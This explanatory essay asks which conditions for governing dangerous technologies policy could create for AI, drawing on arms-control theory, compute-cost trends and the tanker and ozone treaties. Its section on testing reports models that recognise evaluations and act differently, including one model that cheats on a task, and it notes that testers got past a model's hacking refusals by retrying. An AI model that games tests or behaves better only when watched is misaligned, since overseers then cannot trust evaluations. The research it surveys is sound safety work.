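# Which conditions for successful AI governance deliberate policy could create

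## What conditions have accompanied successful governance of dangerous technologies?

AI governance means the regime of rules, institutions and expectations through which states and companies try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Many proposals for AI borrow from older regimes for nuclear, chemical and biological technology, some of which lasted for decades while others collapsed or never got past negotiation. Researchers have tried to identify the circumstances that made the difference, or conditions for success. Some of these conditions conflict with fixed features of AI, which are properties that no plausible policy could remove soon enough to matter. Other conditions are buildable, meaning that they are weak or missing now but governments could deliberately strengthen them.

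Most proposals target a small group of companies, known as frontier developers, and two things they hold, compute and model weights. Frontier developers are organisations able to train AI models at or near the best current level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Compute is the processing power used for training, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Training produces the model weights, a file of numbers that anyone with enough hardware can use to run the model. Chips and weights pose very different problems for a regulator. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by researchers from companies, universities and think tanks, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that inspectors can count and track chips, while models, code and data cost almost nothing to copy.

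### What counts as success

A regime can succeed at three levels: states adopt it, they obey it, and the harm falls as a result. Regimes succeed at one level but fail at another more often than one might expect. States adopted the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts this in its case studies of five security agreements.

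Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows nearly the reverse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the war of 2003. Arms control can fail even after a state gives up the forbidden weapons if outsiders cannot tell that it has.

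The nuclear record is mixed. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024) reports in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that only ten have ever acquired them, that one of those (South Africa) dismantled its arsenal, and that no state has used one in war since 1945. Yet the established nuclear powers still modernise their stockpiles and threaten to use them. Vermeer defines a governance failure as a widely regretted outcome that follows from a breach of existing controls. This definition covers cheating but excludes regimes that nobody adopted and regimes that everyone obeyed but that did nothing about the harm. A regime's effect on harm is harder to judge than its adoption or compliance with it, because that requires a comparison with a world without the treaty.

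### Six recurring conditions

Dangerous technologies are easier to govern when few actors can build them, because each additional actor has to agree and might defect. The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons needed agreement only between Washington and Moscow. Brundage and colleagues note that some other treaties collapsed as more nations gained access to the underlying technology.

Those few actors have to believe the harm is real. Hiroshima gave governments a shared understanding of what a nuclear weapon does. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 studies, finds that researchers regularly point to the lack of any comparable consensus about AI. But belief alone didn't produce a deal on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, on one account because it looked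 like a way to lock in American dominance.

Compliance has to be visible. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships and other capital ships without inspections because spies could reliably track the construction of such large ships, as Coe and Vaynman explain.

The firms that make the technology should benefit from the rule, or at least find it acceptable. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets, and that treaty has an inspectorate. The United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information, and that treaty still has no inspectors.

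Giving up a technology is also easier when a substitute exists. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper comparing AI with older weapons, notes that armies could meet most of the objectives of chemical weapons with conventional ones. Where no good substitute exists, a regime can make restraint easier to accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects civilian nuclear plants but also supports its members' peaceful use of nuclear energy.

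A rule also needs a line that everyone can recognise, preferably one that brings disgrace on anyone who crosses it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their production, since use on a battlefield is visible to others. Disgrace is not always enough. Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons on Syrian civilians and, according to Brundage and colleagues, suffered minimal consequences.

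### The price of letting inspectors in

Scholars have theorized most about visible compliance. Coe and Vaynman start by asking why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms. Arming is expensive (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016), and rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power without paying for it. Fear of secret cheating seems to stop them, yet a state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse.

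Their answer is a trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, state B might arm and state A watches. In each period B can secretly invest in weapons at a cost *k*. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes known at once. If it fails, A still notices the attempt with probability τ. A offers B a better settlement of their dispute in exchange for restraint, and withdraws the offer if it catches B cheating. As long as B keeps inspectors out, a workable deal exists exactly when

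δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is the surplus that the two sides share by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* is how much better off B would be if newly armed than if caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward B could lose, multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered. If λ is 0.1 and A relies on spies and satellites, with τ at 0.2, the chance of discovery is 0.28. Inspectors who raised τ to 0.8 would increase that chance to 0.82.

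Inspectors can help state A detect whether state B is cheating on an arms deal, but they also see the weak points of B's bases, targets for a strike, and people whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit. Inspections can therefore improve A's prospects in a war and worsen B's. A deal has to allow enough inspection to deter B from cheating but reveal little enough that A won't exploit what it learns. If each gain in detection greatly reduces B's security, no level of inspection meets both requirements, and the two sides arm even though both would prefer a deal.

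The historical evidence fits fairly well. Between the world wars, France demanded inspections to be sure of Germany's military inferiority, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered arms that each side could monitor from outside, and the superpowers agreed to inspections only where both judged the trade-off mild. Coe and Vaynman estimate that these arms races, together with the Iraq case, account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

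The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations in order to protect the negotiating process. The second complaint reveals a real gap in the model, which assumes that A responds once it detects cheating. If A overlooks violations, a higher τ does not help, and a regime with excellent inspectors can still fail because no one is willing to act on their findings.

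### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined why the trade-off is mild for some technologies and crippling for others. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so calling one "dual use" explains little. They split the concept into two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the economy use it. A deal needs more inspection when distinguishability is low, and those inspections reveal more sensitive information if the technology is also highly integrated.

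Vaynman and Volpe then classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Several changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

| | Narrow use | Use throughout the forces or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft, artillery: many deals, with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites from 1970: almost no deals |

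The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the bottom right corner, the "dead zone", and it has the verification problems already described.

Their best evidence comes from technologies that changed over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for extensive inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. Within a decade the two kinds of rocket had diverged. Missiles went into hardened silos, while space launchers grew larger and stayed on well-known open pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the missile limits of the 1970s followed.

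Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. Early ones had obvious purposes, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could do without verification provisions. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite could repair it or sabotage it, and three rounds of US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The same two governments signed a missile treaty, SALT II, in June 1979 while their anti-satellite talks were stalled, so worsening relations alone do not easily explain the failure. This comparison is unusually close to an experiment for this field because it holds the rivals and the year roughly constant. The satellite case also shows that distinguishability can change within ten years without anyone planning it.

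Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one from the outside, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings to tell them apart. That access could also expose many other military and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts at control to meet insurmountable obstacles, and suggest that states regulate behaviour, which others can observe, more than possession. The drawback is that states can respond only after the damage is done.

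That verdict is an extrapolation, because AI was not among the 24 technologies studied. The study left out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and the researchers describe AI as an enabling technology. Cyber weapons and drones are related to AI, so their cases are suggestive, but they are not direct evidence about it.

The same scheme can also support a more hopeful reading. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They argue that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, would be different because it would need the very largest data centres, unlike most civilian AI work, and because no economy would depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. They also think that each side would prefer restraint if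 it trusted the other to hold back, so monitoring could work even if it were far from perfect. The argument is weaker if superintelligence is reached through successive commercial models, because a superintelligence project would then be harder to distinguish from ordinary commercial training. Katzke and Futerman also concede that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

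### Where the published lists agree

Several authors have listed factors that make control more or less likely, or lessons for those who design it. Their lists overlap less than one would expect given their shared subject.

| Condition | Brundage and colleagues | Wasil and colleagues | Vermeer | Dasdan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Few states needed | – | Resources needed to compete | Entry barriers |
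| Shared belief in the harm | Perceived horror | – | Consensus on risks | – |
| Visible compliance | States can check one another | Verification | Physical assets open to control | Verification |
| Producers can accept the rule | – | Protection of proprietary information | Public-private partnership | – |
| Substitutes or forgone benefits | Low military value | Sharing of benefits | – | Substitutes, strategic value |
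| Clear line and stigma | Clear line, horror | – | Consensus on norms | Dual use, reputational costs |

Visible compliance is the only condition that appears in all four lists. This is some reason to treat it as the central condition, but the lists are not independent, because Dasdan's entries on dual use and verification rely partly on Vaynman and Volpe.

The gaps mostly reflect different purposes. Brundage and colleagues ask when a ban on a weapon will hold. Wasil and colleagues ask how to design an agreement, so they add two features of a good treaty, a distribution of power that the strongest members can accept and a way to adapt as the technology changes. Vermeer asks which past governance model suits which kind of AI. Vermeer suggests that a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that someone can monitor.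 To Vermeer, AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain looks more like genetic engineering, and low-risk AI looks more like the internet. Whether AI meets a condition may therefore depend on the kind of AI.

Dasdan is the most pessimistic, rating AI as less favourable than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on most of eight dimensions. One of these, time, is on none of the other lists. Chemical weapons were used on a large scale in 1915 but not comprehensively banned until 1993, and Dasdan conjectures that AI will allow a much shorter interval between credible evidence of danger and deployment. The paper's computer-checked proofs cover its game theory, not the comparison, which Dasdan says is one author's qualitative judgement.

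Brundage and colleagues write that the AI community can influence some of these conditions but not others. For example, research might make offensive uses of AI easier to distinguish from defensive ones.

### How much weight the list can bear

Past cases are a weak basis for prediction because they are few and researchers tend to choose the famous ones. Vermeer picked nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. Wasil and colleagues studied five agreements that all came into being, so their sample can't show whether failed negotiations had the same features. Hatz collects similar worries from the nuclear literature: history offers no counterfactuals, the sample is often a single case, and the surviving record may be biased. Vaynman and Volpe do better because they include failures and try to cover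 every type of armament, but they assigned the categories themselves, and many of their cells hold only a handful of cases.

Politics may also explain some of the success that these lists credit to technology. According to the New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. An article in War on the Rocks finds that agreements are possible in tense periods as well as in calmer ones. If politics matters in this way, a technology could meet every condition on these lists for years before a change of government allowed an agreement.

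Some of the conditions that accompany successful governance may be results of it. The small number of nuclear-armed states probably made control easier, but it is presumably also in part an achievement of the non-proliferation regime, since by Vermeer's account dozens of countries could build or acquire the weapons and have not done so. Inspectorates are an even clearer case because treaties created them, and a century of legal prohibition has reinforced the stigma on chemical weapons. This makes it harder to forecast whether AI governance will work, because a checklist drawn from mature regimes will make every young one look hopeless. It is more encouraging for anyone asking what policy could build, because at least some of these conditions did not exist at the start.

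## Which features of AI can policy not change?

One way to tell fixed features of AI from conditions that policy could create is to ask whether a feature would remain if the leading governments agreed to change it and had five years to do so. If it would, it is fixed. The test deliberately assumes political agreement, which is often the hardest part, so a feature that would remain is a real constraint on any regime. A feature that governments could change may still persist because they never agree to change it.

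The usual candidates come out as follows.

| Feature | Verdict | What governments could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone holding weights can copy them for almost nothing, and nobody can recall them | Fixed | How hard weights are to steal (slowly) |
| Developers publish some weights | Changeable | Whether and when they publish |
| One model serves civilian and military ends | Fixed | Which uses are legal |
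| AI has very high commercial and strategic value | Fixed | Who receives the returns |
| A given capability gets cheaper over time | Fixed in direction | How fast the cost falls |
| Dangerous abilities are hard to measure before use | Slow to change | Assessors' access, tools and funding |
| Models may behave differently when tested | Slow to change | How large the difference is |

### Copying, publishing and stealing weights

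Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, alter and share them, and no agreement between governments could recall the copies. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, the developer can then no longer monitor or ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but whoever has the weights can often undo that training. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it refused some hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

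Developers can choose not to publish a model's weights, though, and instead let customers query it through an interface that the developer controls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) contrasts this with the irreversible spread that follows a release of weights. Within much less than five years, governments that agreed on a rule could forbid or delay the release of the most dangerous models. So far they have mostly left the choice to developers. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). A ban would have drawbacks, since open weights let organisations run a model without sending data to its maker, and some safety research is impossible without them.

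Theft is harder to classify as something policy can or cannot change. Better security can reduce the number of groups able to steal weights and slow their spread, but it doesn't make the weights any less copyable. If even one thief publishes the file, the result is the same as a release.

### One model, many uses

Some scholars think AI is too general to govern as a single technology. Vaynman and Volpe come close to this view when they put AI in the "dead zone", while Vermeer would govern different kinds of AI differently.

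Cybersecurity shows why it is reasonable to worry that policy cannot separate AI's harmful uses from its helpful ones. When AISI ran its tests, it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be the open-weight model best able to carry out cyberattacks. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, The Next Web reports. Its successor, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by a research institute that tracks AI trends. Attackers and defenders both need to understand what a fix repairs. Governments could outlaw the attacks, but five years of agreement would not produce a model that can analyze security flaws only for people with good intentions.

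Pilz and colleagues suggest avoiding this difficulty by regulating training at the frontier instead of AI in general. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in general-purpose models that need a great deal of compute. Few organisations can pay for such models, so a government could require them to test for dangerous abilities and monitor their largest deployments. Katzke and Futerman's case for controlling a superintelligence project relies on a similarly narrow focus.

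The narrower target helps because a regulator can find a very large training run without first deciding what the model is for. But it can miss specialised models that need little compute. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the same year. Specialised biological models could help someone design a pathogen while staying far below a government's threshold for frontier training. A regulator also can't tell from the size of a training run whether an army will use the resulting model.

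### The value of the technology

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies don't spend that much on something they could easily give up. Governments might tax the profits, share the benefits or prohibit particular uses, but they could not make the technology worth little by agreement.

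High value makes agreements harder but not impossible. In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, it raises *G*, the gain from arming in secret, so a deal needs a better chance of detection or a larger reward for restraint. Having more developers also makes agreements harder. Dasdan draws on a standard result from game theory. If the private gain from defecting stays the same while the harm is spread over *N* actors, each bears only about 1/*N* of the harm it causes, so the incentive to defect grows with *N*. A valuable technology is therefore easiest to restrain while few actors can build it, and falling costs let more of them do so.

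### Why yesterday's best model gets cheap

Suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor *r* every year. A training run that costs *C* today then costs *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. For a $1 billion run, a threefold yearly fall and four years, the result is

$1,000,000,000 / 3⁴ = $1,000,000,000 / 81 ≈ $12.3 million

This calculation assumes that the price of chips stays constant. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same run would cost about $3 million. That figure excludes researchers' salaries, data and failed experiments, so an outsider would pay more. Even so, a great many companies could finance a project that only a handful could finance before.

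Costs have fallen this much before. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The best models can stay expensive throughout. Pilz and colleagues describe performance as a function of investment, *p* = *f*(*i*), and treat better algorithms and cheaper chips as a shift of the whole curve. The shift has two effects:

- The *access effect* is that a given performance now costs less, so more actors can reach it.
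- The *performance effect* is that a given budget now buys more, so those who spend most can train something better than before.

In one illustration, a large investor is the first to reach "Capability X". After further improvements, a mid-sized company reaches it too, and eventually so does an individual. By then, the large investor has moved well beyond X. Leaders also raise their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and its successor GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

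The condition that few actors can build the technology may therefore keep holding at the frontier, even as it weakens over time for each particular capability. How reassuring this is depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, leaders may be able to use their better models to find and repair flaws before others use weaker models to exploit them. Biology is more worrying, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks wherever performance hits a ceiling, because the access effect still lets others catch up.

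Governments might slow the fall in cost considerably by agreeing to discourage the publication of new methods, but they could not reverse it. Companies already keep many methods to themselves. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but released almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still spread when employees change jobs, when someone leaks them, or when another laboratory makes the same discovery, and those already public will stay public.

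### How fast the cost falls

The threefold rate in the example is moderate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates a rate of about three times a year from the prices of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This is evidence more about running models than about training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites this figure along with two others. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halves every eight months (about 2.8 times a year), and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guesses about four times a year.

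The agreement between these three is misleading, because estimates in the wider literature vary greatly. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho finds published estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers catching up to a capability that someone else has already reached, and its figure is higher than Ho's best guess.

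| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Cost of a $1 billion run after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23 times | Experiments described by Epoch AI | $40 million |
| 3 times | Gundlach and colleagues | $12 million |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | $100,000 |
| 60 times | MIRI | $77 |

The $77 in the last row is better read as a warning against extending a rate from a short period and a few models over four years than as a realistic cost of training a frontier-level model. But even the slowest rate in the table cuts the cost by 96%, so the cost falls whichever estimate is right.

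The first row comes from small experiments, described in Ho's article, that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in small training runs and 26 times less in runs about thirty times larger. If the savings from many improvements grow with scale in this way, big developers gain more from them than small ones do, and the access effect is weaker than an estimate based on a single average. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the largest experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the scale at which the 2.23 figure applies.

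Followers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the compute. To the extent that followers catch up this way, their low costs depend on access to the leaders' models, and leaders can restrict that access. Distillation is probably not the whole explanation, because some of the studies that found very fast progress tried to exclude it.

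### How far behind open-weight models are

How far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones is a more direct measure of how quickly a capability reaches everyone. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months.

Open-weight models seem to take somewhat longer to catch up with closed models in cyber capabilities. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, but the two organisations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened. AISI also cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and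 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The shortest estimates probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not.

Even ten months gives hospitals and power companies little time to repair their systems before attackers can use the same abilities without safeguards. Unlike the falling cost of training, this lag depends directly on whether developers publish weights. If the leading governments agreed to stop the release of the most capable models' weights, the public would have to wait until someone outside the agreement trained an equivalent model, though states and large companies could still train their own.

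### Measuring danger before release

A regulator who wants to restrict only dangerous models has to know which ones are dangerous. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, such as its error in predicting text, from its capabilities, the real-world problems it can solve. Performance improves smoothly, while capabilities can appear abruptly and are harder to predict. Developers may also overlook a dangerous ability until many people are using the model.

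In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers share their models' pretraining loss so that models can be compared by it. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. A regulator could read this number more easily than a hundred benchmark scores, but could learn little from it about which abilities a model has gained. When OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster, for example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) had to work out what the change meant in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

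Loss also misses much of what makes models capable. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. If closed models are similar, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

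Direct tests of dangerous abilities also have problems. AISI's simulated company networks have no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. When a model stalls halfway through an attack, AISI often can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do.

Governments could slowly improve measurement by paying for more realistic networks, private questions and better access for outside assessors. But progress is not guaranteed, because the models are improving too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report by the evaluation group METR, finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

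### When testing changes the behaviour

AI models can respond to signs that they are being tested. Arms inspectors have always had to worry about people hiding things from them, but measuring a missile does not change its range. A November 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes* examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

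Recognising a test would be harmless if the model's behaviour stayed the same. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators who examined the model's internal activity connected an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse.

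It is unclear whether models behave better or worse when they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely changed. The blogger calls the result tentative, and it covers a single environment. By contrast, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests.

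Hsu and Arnesen suggest a reason. They found that telling a model it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. The line that peralice added also revealed the test's purpose, so the two findings may be compatible. A regulator could correct for a bias that always ran in one direction, but this one seems to depend on what a model infers about each test.

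Models will probably get better at recognising tests as they become more capable, and no agreement is likely to prevent that. It is easier to change how much this recognition affects their behaviour. Developers can train models to behave the same way whether or not they are being tested, and they can compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. These comparisons come too late for the first release of a dangerous model, unless the developer starts with a small group of users.

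### A helpful feature that may not last

The argument for regulating frontier training assumes that the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute. This is true of present methods, but Epoch AI's data give some reason to doubt that it will remain true. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi used less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

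Kimi was catching up, however, to a level already known to be possible because GPT-5 had reached it. Developers who advance the frontier are still spending more each year, and they have good reason to continue if new algorithms benefit large training runs most. Governments will probably still be able to use compute to govern frontier AI for some years, but they can't guarantee this by agreement. If someone found a way to train a leading model on a few hundred chips, governments would lose the narrower target, and five years of cooperation would not restore it.

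## Have past agreements created their own conditions for success?

Knowing when a condition for success first appeared can help show whether governments inherited it or created it. If nobody could check compliance when talks began, but inspectors could twenty years later, the agreement may have made those checks possible.

### Oil tankers

Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo filled some of its empty tanks with seawater for stability and washed out the others. About 0.4% of the oil had stuck to the tank walls, and the captain pumped the oily mixture overboard before the next port because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates the loss at about 400 tons for an average voyage and a million tons or more a year worldwide.

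Governments first tried to regulate the dumping itself. A 1954 convention prohibited oily discharges within 50 nautical miles of a coast, but left tankers mostly free elsewhere. Szepes, in *MARPOL 73/78*, explains that only the country where a ship was registered, its flag state, could prosecute, and flag states were reluctant to do so. A 1969 amendment changed the discharge standards but not the enforcement. The convention that replaced these rules, signed in 1973 and known as MARPOL, had three limits on discharges:

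- Near coasts and in protected areas, the discharge must leave no visible trace of oil.
- Elsewhere, a tanker may release at most 60 litres of oil per mile.
- Over a whole voyage without cargo, it may release at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, the last limit works out at

100,000 / 15,000 ≈ 6.7 tons

compared with the 400 tons it would otherwise have dumped. Full compliance would have nearly ended the problem, but the limits were hard to check. An aircraft could spot a slick near the shore, but it could hardly measure litres per mile in the open ocean, and those cases still went to the flag state's courts. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could catch a breach of the total limit, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue. Exporting countries, however, had little reason to delay their own customers.

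MARPOL also required equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater and have their own pipes, so the ballast doesn't touch the oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water, which, as the National Academies explain, dissolves much of the residue. Under a 1978 protocol that revised the rules, large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two systems, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast, and later ones needed both. Inspectors in any port could see whether a ship had the required equipment and detain the ship if it didn't.

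In *Regime Design Matters*, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared the industry's compliance with discharge limits and with equipment standards. Compliance with the equipment standards was "dramatically higher". In his book on the subject, he calls discharge limits "a failed strategy" and equipment standards "a successful strategy".

The effect of a treaty's design is usually hard to isolate, because treaties differ in which countries they bind, when they apply and what problems they address. But the two tanker rules applied to the same countries in the same period, and breaking either one saved money, so differences in political will or the economy can't easily explain the gap.

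The rule that failed was also the one the industry preferred, even though producers' acceptance is one of the usual conditions for success. Oil and shipping companies supported the discharge limits, while most shipping states opposed the equipment rules. Segregated ballast added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 a voyage in oil. But independent tanker owners often carried other people's oil, so they did not necessarily keep the saving.

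Mitchell attributes the equipment rule's success to greater transparency, credible penalties, lower costs for governments (which could use existing ship inspection systems) and the prevention of violations before they happened. A captain could break the discharge limit unobserved on every voyage, but an owner avoiding the equipment rule had to do so in front of the shipbuilder and surveyors, and then take the ship into foreign ports for decades. Because the equipment rule had all these advantages at once, the comparison can't show how much visibility alone contributed. It still complicates Vaynman and Volpe's advice to regulate behaviour more than possession, since in this case the equipment was much easier to see than the behaviour.

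The effect on the sea is less certain. Szepes cites estimates that ships released 2 million tons of oil a year in the late 1980s and 450,000 tons by 2007. But crews can bypass the equipment, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in 2002 that illegal routine discharges still exceeded eight *Exxon Valdez* spills a year, or about 280,000 tons.

Policy created this condition for segregated ballast, since owners got no return on the expense. For crude oil washing, the condition partly existed already. According to Barker and Allsop's *Crude Oil Washing*, the practice became standard on very large tankers because it reduced the time spent washing tanks with water. The 1978 conference then accepted it as an alternative for existing ships.

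The rule also needed a powerful sponsor. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how leadership passed from Britain to the United States. Britain had moderate influence and little evidence about which rules would work, while the United States had far more influence and could learn from over fifteen years of failed policy. Shipping states accepted segregated ballast largely because the United States was proposing double hulls, which cost even more. The rules entered into force in 1983, 29 years after the first convention. Shipowners had to plan for them sooner, because the building dates that determined a tanker's obligations began in 1980.

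### The price of staying outside the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics, but they damaged the ozone layer. In 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes as a framework for research and the exchange of information. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and required cuts in CFCs. Two conditions for success were missing when it was negotiated. Most uses of CFCs had no ready substitute, and any country that stayed out could sell CFCs to the former customers of countries that joined.

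Article 4 of the treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), deals with the second problem by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and a ban on exports to those countries followed in 1993. A simple inequality shows why this might work. Suppose a country gains *g* by staying out and using CFCs freely, and that trade with the whole world in the restricted goods is worth *T* to it. If members account for a share *m* of that trade, the country does better by joining when

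*mT* > *g*

If *g* is half of *T*, the country should join once members account for more than half of the trade. Each new member raises *m* and so increases the pressure on the remaining countries. Conversely, a small club exerts almost no pressure. The protocol avoided a weak start because it could not enter into force until countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

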